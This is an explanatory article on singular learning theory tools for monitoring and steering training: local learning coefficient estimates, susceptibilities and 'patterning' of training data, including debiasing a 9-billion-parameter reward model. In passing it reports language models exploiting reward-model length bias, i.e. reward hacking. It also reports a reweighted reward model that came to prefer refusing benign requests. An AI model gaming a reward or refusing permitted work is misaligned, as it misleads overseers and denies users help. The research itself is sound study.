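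The theory did less well as a guide to timing. It implies that memorisation should eventually win for any finite set of rules, yet models trained on 362 or more rules were still using the general method when training ended at 150,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons, including limited capacity and too little training, without settling on one. Within those steps, a developer would not have needed to stop any of these runs to prevent the predicted switch.

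### Working out what has changed

In these experiments, whether the LLC rose or fell did not show whether a change was good or bad. It fell as the modular-addition network began to generalise, but also as the regression model became less reliable on large inputs. It rose as the regression model learned to use its examples. According to Carroll and colleagues, it also rises when a model switches from the general method to memorising 128 rules. A rule such as "stop when the LLC rises" would therefore prevent a good change in one case and a bad one in another.

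Thresholds are also hard to set. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of their network, which might have supplied a threshold. With 53 numbers and 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give 80,896 for the generalising solution and at most 27,136 for the memorising solution, yet the measured LLC falls as the network goes from memorising to generalising. The two values aren't comparable, because the memorising formula holds the first layer's weights fixed and so counts the freedom of fewer parameters. Cullen and colleagues themselves rely on comparisons between estimates made with the same sampler settings, not on absolute values.

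A more promising approach is to measure parts of the network separately. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) does this for the 16 attention heads of a two-layer language model like the one Hoogland and colleagues used. The sampler moves the weights of one head and keeps all other weights fixed, so the estimate describes that head alone. The researchers can also replace the training data with a particular kind of text, such as computer code, to measure how much of the head's structure matters for that text.

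Heads that did similar jobs had LLC curves of similar shape. A clustering program given only the curves sorted the heads into the same groups the researchers had found by examining what each head did. But the curves start out alike and separate gradually, and Wang and colleagues say they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently without seeing how the curves developed over training. A developer partway through a run would have only part of each curve, and so less evidence for grouping the heads.

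Wang and colleagues' most precise result on timing concerns the two induction heads. One head's LLC, measured on code, peaked several thousand steps before the other's. To check this, they disabled each head in turn and measured how well the model could still use its context. The remaining head began to contribute at about the time its own LLC peaked. The LLC therefore correctly showed which head was changing and when, but its peak coincided with the change in behaviour and so gave no advance warning.

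### A jump at one checkpoint

In these four studies, the researchers never changed a run because of an LLC estimate, nor did they fix a stopping rule in advance and then test it on new runs. An example helps show what such a test would have to establish. Suppose a developer plans a run of 500,000 steps and estimates the LLC every 1,000 steps. After staying near 40 for some time, the estimate is 55 at step 200,000. The next safety tests are due at step 210,000, and the developer has to decide whether to pause the run.

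The jump may be noise. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 4.2 between estimates made with different random seeds. If the developer's estimates vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 5.9. With normally distributed errors, a rise of 15 or more would occur by chance in about three of every 500 comparisons. Averaging four estimates at each checkpoint would almost eliminate these chance rises. The four estimates need different seeds. Hoogland and colleagues reset the sampler to the same seed at each checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother but hides the variation between seeds.

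An alarm can be false even when the jump that triggered it is real. Suppose a run typically contains 20 real jumps, one of which precedes a harmful change, and the developer's rule catches that one 90% of the time but wrongly flags 10% of the other 19. The rule will then produce an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones per run, so about a third of its alarms will be correct. At that rate, pausing is worthwhile only if catching the harmful change now, instead of at the next tests, saves more than about three times the cost of a pause. Calculating the real rates would take many comparable runs with known outcomes, which is feasible for small models but very expensive for the largest ones.

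The developer also needs to know the lead time and subtract the time it takes to obtain the estimate. Training the two-layer language model took about 6 hours, while estimating its LLC took 200. If those estimates covered a checkpoint every 100 steps, each took about 24 minutes. In that time the model would have trained for another 3,300 steps, but the fall in the LLC before the induction heads formed lasted 2,000. Because the sampler's chains are independent, running them on several processors at once can shorten the delay. For their additional runs, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains and needed only about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips, compared with 1.5 for training.

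Lead time matters less if the developer has saved checkpoints. Someone who discovers a harmful change at step 210,000 can return to step 199,000 and lose only some computing time. An early warning is much more useful when the damage can't be undone, for instance if the model can act on outside systems during training, or when the scheduled tests would miss the change. If the tests would miss it, the developer can't wait for them to confirm the alarm and has to know what the jump indicates about the model.

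The sensible response in the example is probably to run the tests at step 200,000 instead of waiting. Testing early costs far less than pausing, so it is justified even if most alarms are false. It would also count as an intervention if the results led the developer to do something that would have been too late by the time of the later tests. A pause alone achieves little, because the model will go through the same change once training resumes unless the developer alters something, such as the learning rate or the training data.

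### AISI's research questions

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats monitoring and early intervention as unsolved problems. In *Learning Theory*, part of its published research agenda, AISI observes that training runs with the same architecture can end in quite different solutions. It asks which measurements distinguish these outcomes, giving the training loss and the LLC as examples suggested by SLT. It also asks whether developers can track such measurements efficiently in large training runs, early enough to intervene. AISI hopes this would allow action "before harm is done and before money is spent".

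AISI asks what means of controlling training exist and whether there is a reliable theory of how well they work. Developers could intervene at a few critical moments or adjust training continuously in response to measurements. A stopping rule based on stage boundaries assumes that particular moments matter. Some studies suggest that neural networks, like animal brains, have critical periods in which they must acquire certain abilities or remain impaired, but AISI says that systematic investigation is lacking. Knowing the exact step at which a behaviour arose would be of little practical use if a developer could correct it just as well after training.

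AISI also asks whether the LLC, measured throughout training, can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty. The experiments so far have covered text prediction, regression and modular addition, which have no obvious equivalent of a change in honesty.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions, adds a further difficulty because the training data change as the model improves and encounters different situations. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on how transitions appear under these conditions. An LLC estimate made on the latest data could jump just because the data changed. Repeating the estimate on a fixed set of examples would help separate changes in the model from changes in the data, but the developer would have to choose examples on which the change of interest shows up.

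## Computing which training data to change

A developer who pauses a training run because of a measurement still has to decide what to change before resuming. Changing the training data is an obvious option, but a large dataset holds billions of examples, and the developer has to work out which ones matter. Wang and Murfet devised a method for this, called patterning, which starts from a desired change inside the network and works back to a new weight for each training example. An example with a weight of 2 counts twice in the loss, and one with a weight of 0 doesn't count.

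### From observables to susceptibilities

An observable is any function f(w) of the parameters whose average over the posterior describes some aspect of the network. One example is the loss on a set of test questions. Another is the excess loss, which is the loss at w minus the loss at the trained solution. Its average, multiplied by nβ, is the LLC estimate. An observable can also be specific to one attention head, as in the head-by-head LLC measurements.

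A change in the data changes the loss, which changes the posterior and so the average of f. Suppose that a small fraction h of the total weight moves from the dataset as a whole to one example, and call the loss on that example ℓ(w). The loss on the altered data is then

(1 − h) · L(w) + h · ℓ(w) = L(w) + h · Δ(w)

where Δ(w) = ℓ(w) − L(w) is how much worse the network does on this example than on average. The susceptibility of f to the example, written χ, is the rate at which the average of f changes with h, divided by nβ. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference*, developed the idea for small language models. The word comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an external field.

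It might seem that measuring this rate requires training the network again with h slightly above zero, but a short calculation shows that it doesn't. The posterior gives each setting w a probability proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nβL(w)). Moving to the altered data multiplies this by exp(−nβhΔ(w)), which is roughly 1 − nβhΔ(w) when h is small. Settings that do badly on the example lose probability, and settings that do well on it gain. If ⟨f⟩ is the average of f under the original posterior, the new average is

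(⟨f⟩ − nβh⟨fΔ⟩) / (1 − nβh⟨Δ⟩) ≈ ⟨f⟩ − nβh · (⟨fΔ⟩ − ⟨f⟩⟨Δ⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of f and Δ, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together across the posterior. Dividing the rate of change by nβ gives

χ = −Cov(f, Δ)

A posterior with only two equally probable settings provides a numerical check. At one setting f is 3 and Δ is −1, and at the other f is 7 and Δ is +1. The average of f is 5, and its covariance with Δ is 2. If nβh is 0.1, the formula gives a fall of 0.2 in the average, to 4.8. The exact average is 4.801.

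*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) relates this result to the fluctuation–dissipation theorem of statistical physics, which lets one calculate how a system will respond to a small push from how it fluctuates without one. For a neural network, the fluctuations are the differences between SGLD samples. A researcher records f and the loss on each example at every sample, then computes the covariance between f and each example's loss, so a single set of samples gives the susceptibilities for the whole dataset.

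Statisticians have long used influence functions to estimate how one example affects a model. The classical version requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and in a singular model that inverse doesn't exist. Elliott and Murfet show that the covariance agrees with the classical formula in regular models with plenty of data, and it remains well defined in singular ones. Their calculation also shows that an example tends to have a large susceptibility if its own loss and the observable both change along directions that the rest of the data barely constrain, because posterior samples spread furthest along the flat directions of the loss.

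### Working backwards to the data

With several observables, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ that has one row for each observable and one column for each training example. Let dh be the list of changes in the examples' weights and dμ the resulting list of changes in the observables' averages. (This μ has nothing to do with the curvature μ in the formula for the sampler's settings.) Leaving out the constant factor nβ, as Wang and Murfet do, the two are related by

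dμ = χ dh

Patterning fixes dμ in advance and solves for dh. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different reweightings would give the same result. Patterning picks the one with the smallest sum of squared changes, which disturbs the data least. An operation called the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, written χ†, gives this solution directly:

dh = χ† dμ

A case with two observables and three examples is small enough to solve by hand. Let the rows of χ be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Extra weight on the first example raises only the first observable, extra weight on the second raises only the second observable, and extra weight on the third raises both. The target is to lower the first observable by 1 and raise the second by 1, so dμ = (−1, +1). The changes in weight must then satisfy

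dh₁ + dh₃ = −1 and dh₂ + dh₃ = +1

Any list of weight changes of the form (−1 − t, 1 − t, t) does so. The sum of its squares, 2 + 3t², is smallest when t = 0, so the solution is (−1, +1, 0). If every example started with a weight of 1, the developer would remove the first, double the second and leave the third alone. The third example moves both observables by the same amount, so changing its weight can't help separate them. If the target were instead to raise both observables by 1, the solution would be (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), and the third example's weight would change the most.

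The calculation becomes sensitive to small errors when two observables respond to the data in nearly the same way. If the second row were (0.9, 0.1, 1), the target (−1, +1) would require changes of (−7, 13, 6). If sampling error made that row look like (0.95, 0.05, 1), the calculated changes would be about (−13.7, 26.3, 12.7). An error of 0.05 in two entries would therefore roughly double every change. Elliott and Murfet warn that the pseudo-inverse amplifies errors like this. They recommend ridge regularisation, a variant that damps the weak directions instead of fully inverting them but introduces some bias. If the two rows were identical, no reweighting could separate the observables.

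### Suppressing and amplifying a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried the method on the two-layer language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. They wanted to control its induction circuit, the combination of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. Each of the model's 16 heads supplied one observable, so every token in the text had 16 susceptibilities.

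In a principal component analysis of these numbers, the first component accounted for about 96% of the variation in the original model and the second for about 2%. But earlier work by Baker and colleagues had linked the second component to the induction circuit. This component separates the circuit's heads from the others and gives strongly negative scores to tokens that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. In the abstract of a biology paper, for instance, rare technical terms had strongly negative scores only from their second appearance onwards.

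Each component pairs a pattern across the observables with a pattern across the data. When the target is one component's pattern across the observables, the pseudo-inverse returns that component's pattern across the data. In the worked example, the target (−1, +1) is paired with (−1, +1, 0). Strengthening or weakening the induction circuit therefore means changing each token's weight in proportion to its score on the second component.

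The experiment followed this direction but not the exact proportions. Tokens that scored below −2 received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. Tokens that scored above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between received intermediate weights. Wang and Murfet trained four models in each condition. To save compute, they measured susceptibilities on only enough text for about 4,000 training steps, then trained on that text repeatedly for up to about 20,000 steps. The models in the condition where every token had a weight of 1 trained on the same repeated text, so they provide a fair comparison.

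A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and match repeated sequences more strongly. Models trained with unchanged weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. Because the weights came from a rule with hand-chosen cut-offs, these results support the direction the equation gives but do not test the amounts it predicts.

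In the suppressed models, the heads' susceptibilities to repeated sequences fell to about a tenth of their usual size, but as a side effect, their responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. The amplified models showed smaller differences. Wang and Murfet also compared the loss of one model from each condition on the original, unweighted text. The model trained with unchanged data weights had the lowest loss, followed by the amplified one. The suppressed one had the highest loss, which is unsurprising because repetition is common in ordinary text and copying helps to predict it.

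### Choosing between two rules

In the other main experiment, small transformers had to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as properly nested or not. The string (()) is properly nested and ))(( is not, although both have as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The training data contained no strings like ))((, with equal counts but faulty nesting, so a model could classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the counts were equal.

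The nesting rule rejects the excluded strings and the equal-count rule accepts them, so accuracy on these out-of-distribution strings shows which rule a model has learned. Accuracy is near 1 for a model that checks nesting and near 0 for one that compares counts. This experiment is closer to a safety problem than the induction experiment, because two models with identical scores on familiar data behave differently on new inputs.

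Both rules can reach zero training loss, so internal model selection favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore made the LLC the target. Their two observables were the excess loss around a nesting solution and the excess loss around an equal-count solution. To favour nesting, the target lowers the first and raises the second, as in the worked example, where the answer was the second row minus the first. Subtracting the rows also gives the answer, up to a constant factor, for any two distinct rows with the same sum of squares. Wang and Murfet call this difference the susceptibility gap and used it to rank training examples.

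They took 30 models that Li and colleagues had trained on the task and measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings. The three models with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy represented the nesting rule, and the three with the lowest represented the equal-count rule. "Almost nested" strings such as (()))), which would be correct without the last two parentheses, were at one extreme of the ranking. Giving these strings more weight should raise the LLC of the nesting rule relative to that of the equal-count rule, and so favour equal-count models. "Almost equal" strings, in which the two counts differ by two and closing parentheses tend to run ahead of opening ones, were at the other extreme. Giving these more weight should favour nesting models.

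Wang and Murfet wrote a short description of each kind of string and generated new strings to match, rather than applying the calculated weights to the existing data. For one dataset, they removed 36,600 of the 100,000 negative examples and added two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings. For the other, they removed 67,100 negative examples and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal strings. They then trained 100 new models on each of the three datasets, using 10 random seeds and 10 orderings of the data.

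On the original data, most models learned the equal-count rule and some learned nesting, and the mean out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.310. On the almost-nested data, all 100 models learned the equal-count rule and the mean fell to 0.004. On the almost-equal data, the mean rose to 0.497. Wang and Murfet attribute this smaller change to almost-equal strings being more common to begin with, so adding more makes less difference.

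Both shifts were in the predicted direction, although guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time. The result is striking because both rules classify every added string correctly. Someone who checked only whether the new labels were right would have had no reason to expect a change in what the models learned.

### A prediction that failed

Wang and Murfet also checked whether the new datasets changed the LLCs as intended, by estimating them for 15 of the original models on all three datasets. On the almost-nested data, the LLC of nesting models rose substantially while that of equal-count models hardly changed. On the almost-equal data, they expected the LLC of equal-count models to rise, but it fell, and the LLC of nesting models fell much further. The nesting rule therefore still became simpler relative to the equal-count rule, which explains why retraining favoured it.

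Measured against the full target, the nesting coefficient moved in the right direction both times, but the equal-count coefficient didn't either time. This may be partly because the strings were chosen by their gap. A string can have a large gap because it raises one coefficient or because it lowers the other, and ranking by the gap doesn't distinguish the two.

Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation may no longer hold. The equation gives the slope at the original data, and the slope changes as the data change. In the two-setting example, raising nβh to 3 gives a predicted average of −1, but the true average is 3.01 and cannot fall below 3, the lower of the two values of f. With more than two settings, an average can move in one direction and then reverse.

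A first-order formula is not guaranteed to be accurate for changes as large as those in this experiment. The added strings made up about 18% of the first modified dataset and more than a third of the second. Among 100,000 randomly generated strings, Wang and Murfet typically found about 500 almost-nested ones and 3,700 almost-equal ones. If the original negative examples contained them at similar rates, the first modified dataset had roughly 70 times as many almost-nested strings as before, and the second had roughly 20 times as many almost-equal ones.

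Another possible source of error is what the susceptibility measures. It tracks the average of a fixed observable, here the excess loss on the original data. But an LLC estimate on new data uses the new loss, both to define the posterior and to measure how far the loss rises at the samples. The two quantities can move in opposite directions. For example, with this experiment's sampler settings, nβ = 100 and γ = 500, a direction in parameter space with a curvature of 5 contributes 0.25 to the LLC estimate. If new data double the curvature, the sampler stays closer to the trained solution, and the contribution falls to 0.17 when measured with the old loss but rises to 0.33 when measured with the new loss. This can't be the whole explanation, since the prediction for nesting models on the almost-nested data was correct, but it means that a prediction can fail for reasons other than the size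 of the change.

Testing smaller changes to the data would help to distinguish these explanations. Someone could add almost-equal strings amounting to 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the data and estimate the equal-count LLC each time. If the LLC rose with the smaller additions and fell with the larger ones, the linear approximation would be the cause. If it fell even with the smallest, the cause would be the choice of strings, the sampling or the observable. For now, the equation is more useful for suggesting changes to the data than for predicting their effects, so a developer would still have to retrain the model and check the result.

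### Could a person have chosen the same data?

Wang and Murfet didn't compare their choices with data picked by hand or at random. That leaves open whether the susceptibilities were needed, or whether someone who understood the task could have made the same changes without them.

There is good evidence that a simple rule is enough to select the training data for the induction circuit. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 1 billion parameters, about 300 times as large as Wang and Murfet's. They left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already appeared together in the same context. This rule removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads scored above 80% on matching repeated sequences at some point in training, compared with one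 in the altered model.

Şahin and colleagues also ran the random control that the patterning experiment lacks. They trained another model with the same number of tokens left out of the loss in each context, but chosen at random, and tested all three models at step 5,000 on repeating random sequences. The ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time, the random control 93.5%, and the model trained with the rule 13.3%. The choice of tokens therefore mattered far more than the number left out. As in Wang and Murfet's experiment, suppression raised the loss on ordinary text, but the model kept most of its ability on 34 tasks that require it to work out an answer from examples instead of copying one, with an average accuracy of 19.5% against 20.6%.

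Amplifying the circuit by hand should be just as easy, because the same rule identifies the tokens to weight more heavily. Simple counts can also measure the repetition in a text, without any sampling from a posterior. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) defines the frequency of repetition as the share of tokens that have appeared before, and its reliability as how often such a token is followed by the same token as last time. If four tokens in ten are repeats and two of those four are followed by the same token as before, the frequency is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5.

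Handwritten rules can have gaps. The rule Şahin and colleagues used treats "National" with and without a leading space as different tokens, so the model could still learn to copy between them. Extending the rule to similar tokens reduced copying further but removed more than half of the training tokens from the loss. Susceptibilities might reveal such near-repetitions without anyone having to anticipate them. A fair comparison would train the same small model with each method and measure which suppresses the circuit more for a given rise in loss.

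The parentheses experiment is better evidence that measuring susceptibilities is useful. The susceptibilities indicated that strings with two surplus closing parentheses would push models away from the nesting rule. Someone looking for informative examples might well think of near misses, but could easily have got this direction wrong, because the strings break both rules and either effect would be plausible. To find out how much the susceptibilities contributed, one could ask people who hadn't seen them to propose strings for each purpose, add the same number to the data and compare the retrained models.

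The method also relied on human judgement. Some of the strings at the almost-equal end of the ranking were properly nested, but Wang and Murfet set these aside because they were hard to interpret. They looked for patterns in the incorrect strings and wrote rules to generate more like them. In two further experiments, they chose the edits by hand, without using the patterning equation. They got the idea from a two-dimensional plot of the small language model's susceptibilities, which had a fin-shaped region where spaces were arranged by how many other spaces came before them. When they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces and retrained the model, the fin broke up. When they instead replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, a similar fin formed for brackets.

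Wang and Murfet argue that filtering by hand may fail when a pattern runs through many dissimilar examples, and they expect this of the undesirable patterns they hope to remove for alignment. This is plausible, and would be the strongest reason to calculate the weights. Neither experiment tests it, though, because both patterns turned out to be simple enough to describe in a sentence and find with a short program.

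### What the calculation costs

Wang and Murfet measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on one sample of text, and they count a backward pass as three forward passes. By this count, training the small language model takes about 15 million passes. Measuring enough susceptibilities to plot a single checkpoint takes about 40 million, roughly three times as many as training. The induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many as training.

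The last figure is so large because the sampler has to test every measured sequence at every setting it draws. At 100 sequences per step, 4,000 steps of text contain 400,000 sequences. The sampler drew 1,200 settings for each of the 16 heads, and 400,000 × 1,200 × 16 is about 7.7 billion. The parentheses experiment needed much less computation because it measured only 1,024 strings and relied on people to generalise from them. With 20,000 draws, it took about 20 million passes per model, or seven times the computation needed to train one.

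Trial and error is therefore a serious alternative to patterning for small models. With the compute used to calculate the susceptibilities in the induction experiment, a developer could have trained the model about 500 times on different versions of the data and kept the best one. Patterning is worthwhile only when retraining takes too much compute to repeat that often, which means in large models.

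Wang and Murfet argue that measurement takes less compute relative to training as models get larger. Developers who make the best use of their compute increase training data in proportion to model size, so training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The compute needed to measure a fixed number of examples, for a fixed number of heads, grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model a thousand times larger, measuring one checkpoint would take about 0.3% of the training compute, down from about three times the training compute. Larger models also have more heads, but the number of heads grows much more slowly than training compute.

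This argument holds only if the number of measured examples stays fixed. It works for a checkpoint, or for a small sample that people then generalise from, but not for calculating a separate weight for every training example, because the number of measurements then grows with the training data. With 16 heads and 1,200 draws, weighting the whole dataset would take about 6,400 times as much compute as training, whatever the model's size. The induction experiment took less only because it covered about 8% of a normal run. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* describes the same trade-off for influence functions based on covariances, which scale better than classical ones with model size but worse with dataset size.

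Wang and Murfet propose several ways to reduce the computation. A second model that needs less compute could learn to predict susceptibilities from a measured sample. Developers could also leave out many of the heads, which made little difference in the small model, or reweight the data only during the short periods when a structure is forming. Choosing observables that describe the whole network also reduces the computation, since one set of samples then works for all of them. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses such observables with a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores other models' answers.

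## Removing style bias from a 9-billion-parameter reward model

Developers often train a language model by having it write answers, scoring them with a reward model, and reinforcing those that score well. The reward model learns to score from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, cites figures showing that the preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets. Reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length, which the language models trained on their scores then exploit. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models despite earlier work on removing them.

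Wang and colleagues used patterning to weaken the preference for long and heavily formatted answers in a reward model built on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. This was the first use of patterning on a practical problem, and the network was nearly 3,000 times as large as the one in the induction experiment. They chose style because it is a fairly trivial aspect of behaviour, and developers who can't control it have little reason to expect control over anything more consequential.

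### What RM-Bench measures

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that separates style from correctness. In one example, the correct answer says that the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the two almost equally, at 4.48 and 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

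RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 129 on general knowledge ("chat"), 228 on code, 529 on mathematics, 284 harmful requests that a model should refuse, and 157 benign requests that only sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect answer in the three Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the three Hard ones.

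Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models, and the top-ranked one scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Guessing would score 50% on each split. A model that judged only the content would score about the same on all three.

### From three losses to a weight for every pair

Wang and colleagues began with an ordinary reward model trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public dataset of 77,012 answer pairs. Truncation had made the two answers identical in 2,504 pairs, so they excluded these, leaving 74,508 to reweight.

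The training loss depends on the gap f between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The model assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)) to the preferred answer being better, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31, while a gap of −1 gives a probability of 27% and a loss of 1.31. Averaging this loss over the comparisons in each RM-Bench split gives three observables, the Easy, Normal and Hard losses.

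From SGLD samples around the trained model, the researchers then estimated three susceptibilities for every training pair, one for each split's loss.

The target was (2, −1, −2), which means raising the Easy loss, lowering the Normal loss by half as much, and lowering the Hard loss by as much as the Easy loss rises. The target includes a higher Easy loss because a model that does well on Easy partly by relying on style has to lose some of that advantage when it stops.

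The pseudo-inverse converts the target into a score s for each pair, and the pair's new weight is 1 + 250s. A pair with a score of 0.002 gets a weight of 1.5, and a pair with a score of −0.005 gets −0.25. The researchers handled negative weights by swapping the two answers and dropping the minus sign. The second pair would then train the model to prefer the answer that the dataset marks as worse, with a weight of 0.25.

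Swapping a pair affects the parameters e^f times as strongly as giving it a negative weight, where f is the margin by which the model favours the original choice. For a margin of 2 points, that factor is about 7. Wang and colleagues call the swap a heuristic and are still looking for a more principled treatment. They swapped nearly 4,000 pairs, or 5.3% of the total. Across the dataset, the weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56. They then retrained the model on the reweighted data.

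### Less reliance on style, but no gain in overall accuracy

Averaged over five random seeds, accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, and accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The gap shrank from 45 points to 17, so the retrained model relied much less on style. But it was no better at recognising correct answers when styles matched, since accuracy on Normal fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.4. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose prompts don't overlap with the training data or RM-Bench, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

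Removing the bias lowers accuracy by 14.0 points when the more elaborate answer is correct and raises it by 14.2 points when that answer is wrong, so overall accuracy improves only if the more elaborate answer is correct in less than about half of comparisons. If it were correct in 60% of them, accuracy would fall from 69.5% to 66.8%. The case for removing the bias therefore depends mostly on what happens when a language model trains on the reward model's scores, because the language model can make its answers longer without making them more correct.

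The results behind these averages differ greatly between domains. In chat, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% on Easy and rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on Hard, so style now made almost no difference. In mathematics, accuracy on Hard rose from 21.4% to 35.2%. In code, accuracy on Hard barely changed, from 29.1% to 29.4%, and was still far worse than guessing.

On harmful requests, retraining raised the model's accuracy in choosing the refusal from 96.9% to 99.8% when the harmful answer was more elaborate. When the refusal was more elaborate, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 92.8%, so the model preferred the harmful answer about 7% of the time instead of 1%. The largest fall was on benign requests that sound harmful, where accuracy on Easy dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%.

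### Tracing the fall on benign requests

The correct answer to these benign requests is a helpful reply, and the incorrect one is a refusal. On Easy, the helpful reply is also longer or more heavily formatted. Wang and colleagues suspected that a general push against length had taught the model to prefer refusals, so they searched the training data for phrases typical of refusals to find pairs with the same structure.

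In 3,466 pairs, only the rejected answer was a refusal. In 2,112 of these, the preferred answer was more than twice as long as the refusal. Those pairs had an average weight of just 0.27, compared with 1.07 when the preferred answer was no longer than the refusal. Of the 2,112 pairs, 27% had negative weights, so after the label swap, nearly 580 pairs trained the model to prefer a short refusal to a long, helpful reply.

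Length explains about 60% of the difference between 0.97 and 0.27, and the rest is specific to refusals. When the preferred answer was more than twice as long as the rejected one, but the rejected one was not a refusal, the average weight was 0.56. Almost all of the 2,112 pairs came from the benign but suspiciously framed prompts in WildGuard, a safety dataset. In one pair, the prompt was a request for a scene in which two characters safely put out a campfire, and the rejected answer was a refusal to describe it.

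To test the explanation, the researchers reset the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained the model with five seeds. The pairs make up less than 3% of the data, but resetting their weights reduced the fall on Easy benign requests from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the fall on Normal ones from 16.8 to 4.5. The gain on Hard across all domains was 14.6 points, slightly larger than before, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was still 1.4.

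This is good evidence that the pairs caused most of the problem. Resetting an equal number of other low-weight pairs would have strengthened it by showing whether these particular pairs mattered or any such correction would have helped. The remaining 13-point fall also needs an explanation.

The episode shows a practical advantage of intervening through data. People can read the weights on the examples, look for the part of the intervention that did harm, and undo it. Patterning didn't do this alone, however. The researchers saw the fall on RM-Bench and guessed what kind of training pair might be responsible. The weights supported their guess, and they tested it by retraining.

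### A separate target for each domain

Wang and colleagues also tried a finer target with 15 observables, one for each combination of the five kinds of prompt and three splits. For each kind of prompt, they aimed to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by the same amount while keeping the Normal loss unchanged. They set larger amounts for chat and code than for the other kinds and raised the multiplier from 250 to 350. This produced more drastic weights, with swapped labels for 18.1% of the pairs (more than 13,000).

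The finer target nearly eliminated the fall in accuracy on Easy benign requests, reducing it to 1.7 points. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Three observables, refusal pairs reset | 76.7 | 70.7 | 57.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 |
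| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With 15 observables, accuracy rose by 10.2 points on Hard and 1.7 points overall but fell by 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. The simpler target with the refusal pairs reset looks like the better choice for most purposes, because it gained more on Hard and nearly as much overall, with a third of the loss on RewardBench 2. A more detailed specification improved results on RM-Bench, the benchmark that defined it, and worsened them elsewhere, as one would expect if the weights had overfitted to RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues don't establish whether overfitting is the cause.

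Chat was the one domain where the finer target did more than trade accuracy on Easy for accuracy on Hard. Accuracy rose by 12.1 points on Hard and 4.5 on Normal and fell by only 2.0 on Easy, which suggests that the model became better at judging chat content. In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy rose by 22.7 points on Hard but fell by 17.2 on Easy.

The two sets of weights also differ in how strongly they correlate with answer length. With three observables, a pair's weight tended to be lower when its preferred answer had more words than the rejected one, but the correlation was only −0.23, so length explained about 5% of the variation in the weights. Formatting seemed to matter mainly because formatted answers are longer, since its correlations with the weights almost disappeared among pairs of similar length. With 15 observables, even the correlation with length nearly disappeared.

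Some patterns in these finer weights make sense. Training pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset that other researchers built to counteract style bias, received higher weights on average. Other patterns are harder to justify by reading the examples. Pairs from the Magpie Ultra dataset looked useful, and their susceptibilities suggested that they mostly were, but they received lower weights because they helped more on Easy than on Hard.

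### Comparisons with simpler methods

Because length is the most visible pattern in the weights, Wang and colleagues tested whether a rule based on length alone would work as well as patterning. The rule lowered a pair's weight in proportion to how much longer the preferred answer was, but left pairs with extreme length differences at a weight of 1. In a single run, accuracy rose by 30.0 points on Hard but fell by 41.3 on Easy, leaving Hard well above Easy. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning in a matching run.

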